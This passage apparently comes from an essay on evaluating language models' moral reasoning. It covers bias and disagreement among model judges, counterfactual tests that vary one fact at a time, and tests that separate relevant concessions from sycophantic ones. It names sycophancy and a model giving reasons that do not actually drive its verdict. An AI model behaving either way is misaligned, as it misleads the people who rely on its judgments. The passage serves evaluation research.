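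Using language models as judges adds to the problem. In the study of critical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both a judge and one of the models being judged. The other judge, GPT-5.4, failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency at nearly the same rate as Claude did, which suggests that self-judging did not cause Claude's poor result. But the judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed in 29 per cent of Claude's cases and 30 per cent of Llama's, and these two models had most of the failures. Llama also often ignored the required answer format, so its scores partly reflect formatting errors. If judges favour the same style, as they may when trained in similar ways, their agreement does not show that they are right.

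The tests that Haas and colleagues recommend avoid part of the difficulty, since people who disagree about a verdict may still agree about what should affect it. Coleman and Christie disagreed about whether Hal should pay, but both could accept that the answer depends on whether he has a spare dose and not on the colour of Carla's front door. A tester can change one fact at a time and see whether the verdict and the stated reasons change together. This test doesn't need a judge to rate the prose, and it can show when a model argues well from reasons that don't affect its verdict.

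Henselmans and colleagues want future tests to include someone the decision affects. The machine should reconsider whether Hal must pay if Carla says she has lost her job, but not if she only sounds angrier. Because the experimenter writes Carla's part, they know which has happened, and can count a concession to the job loss as competence and a concession to the anger as sycophancy.
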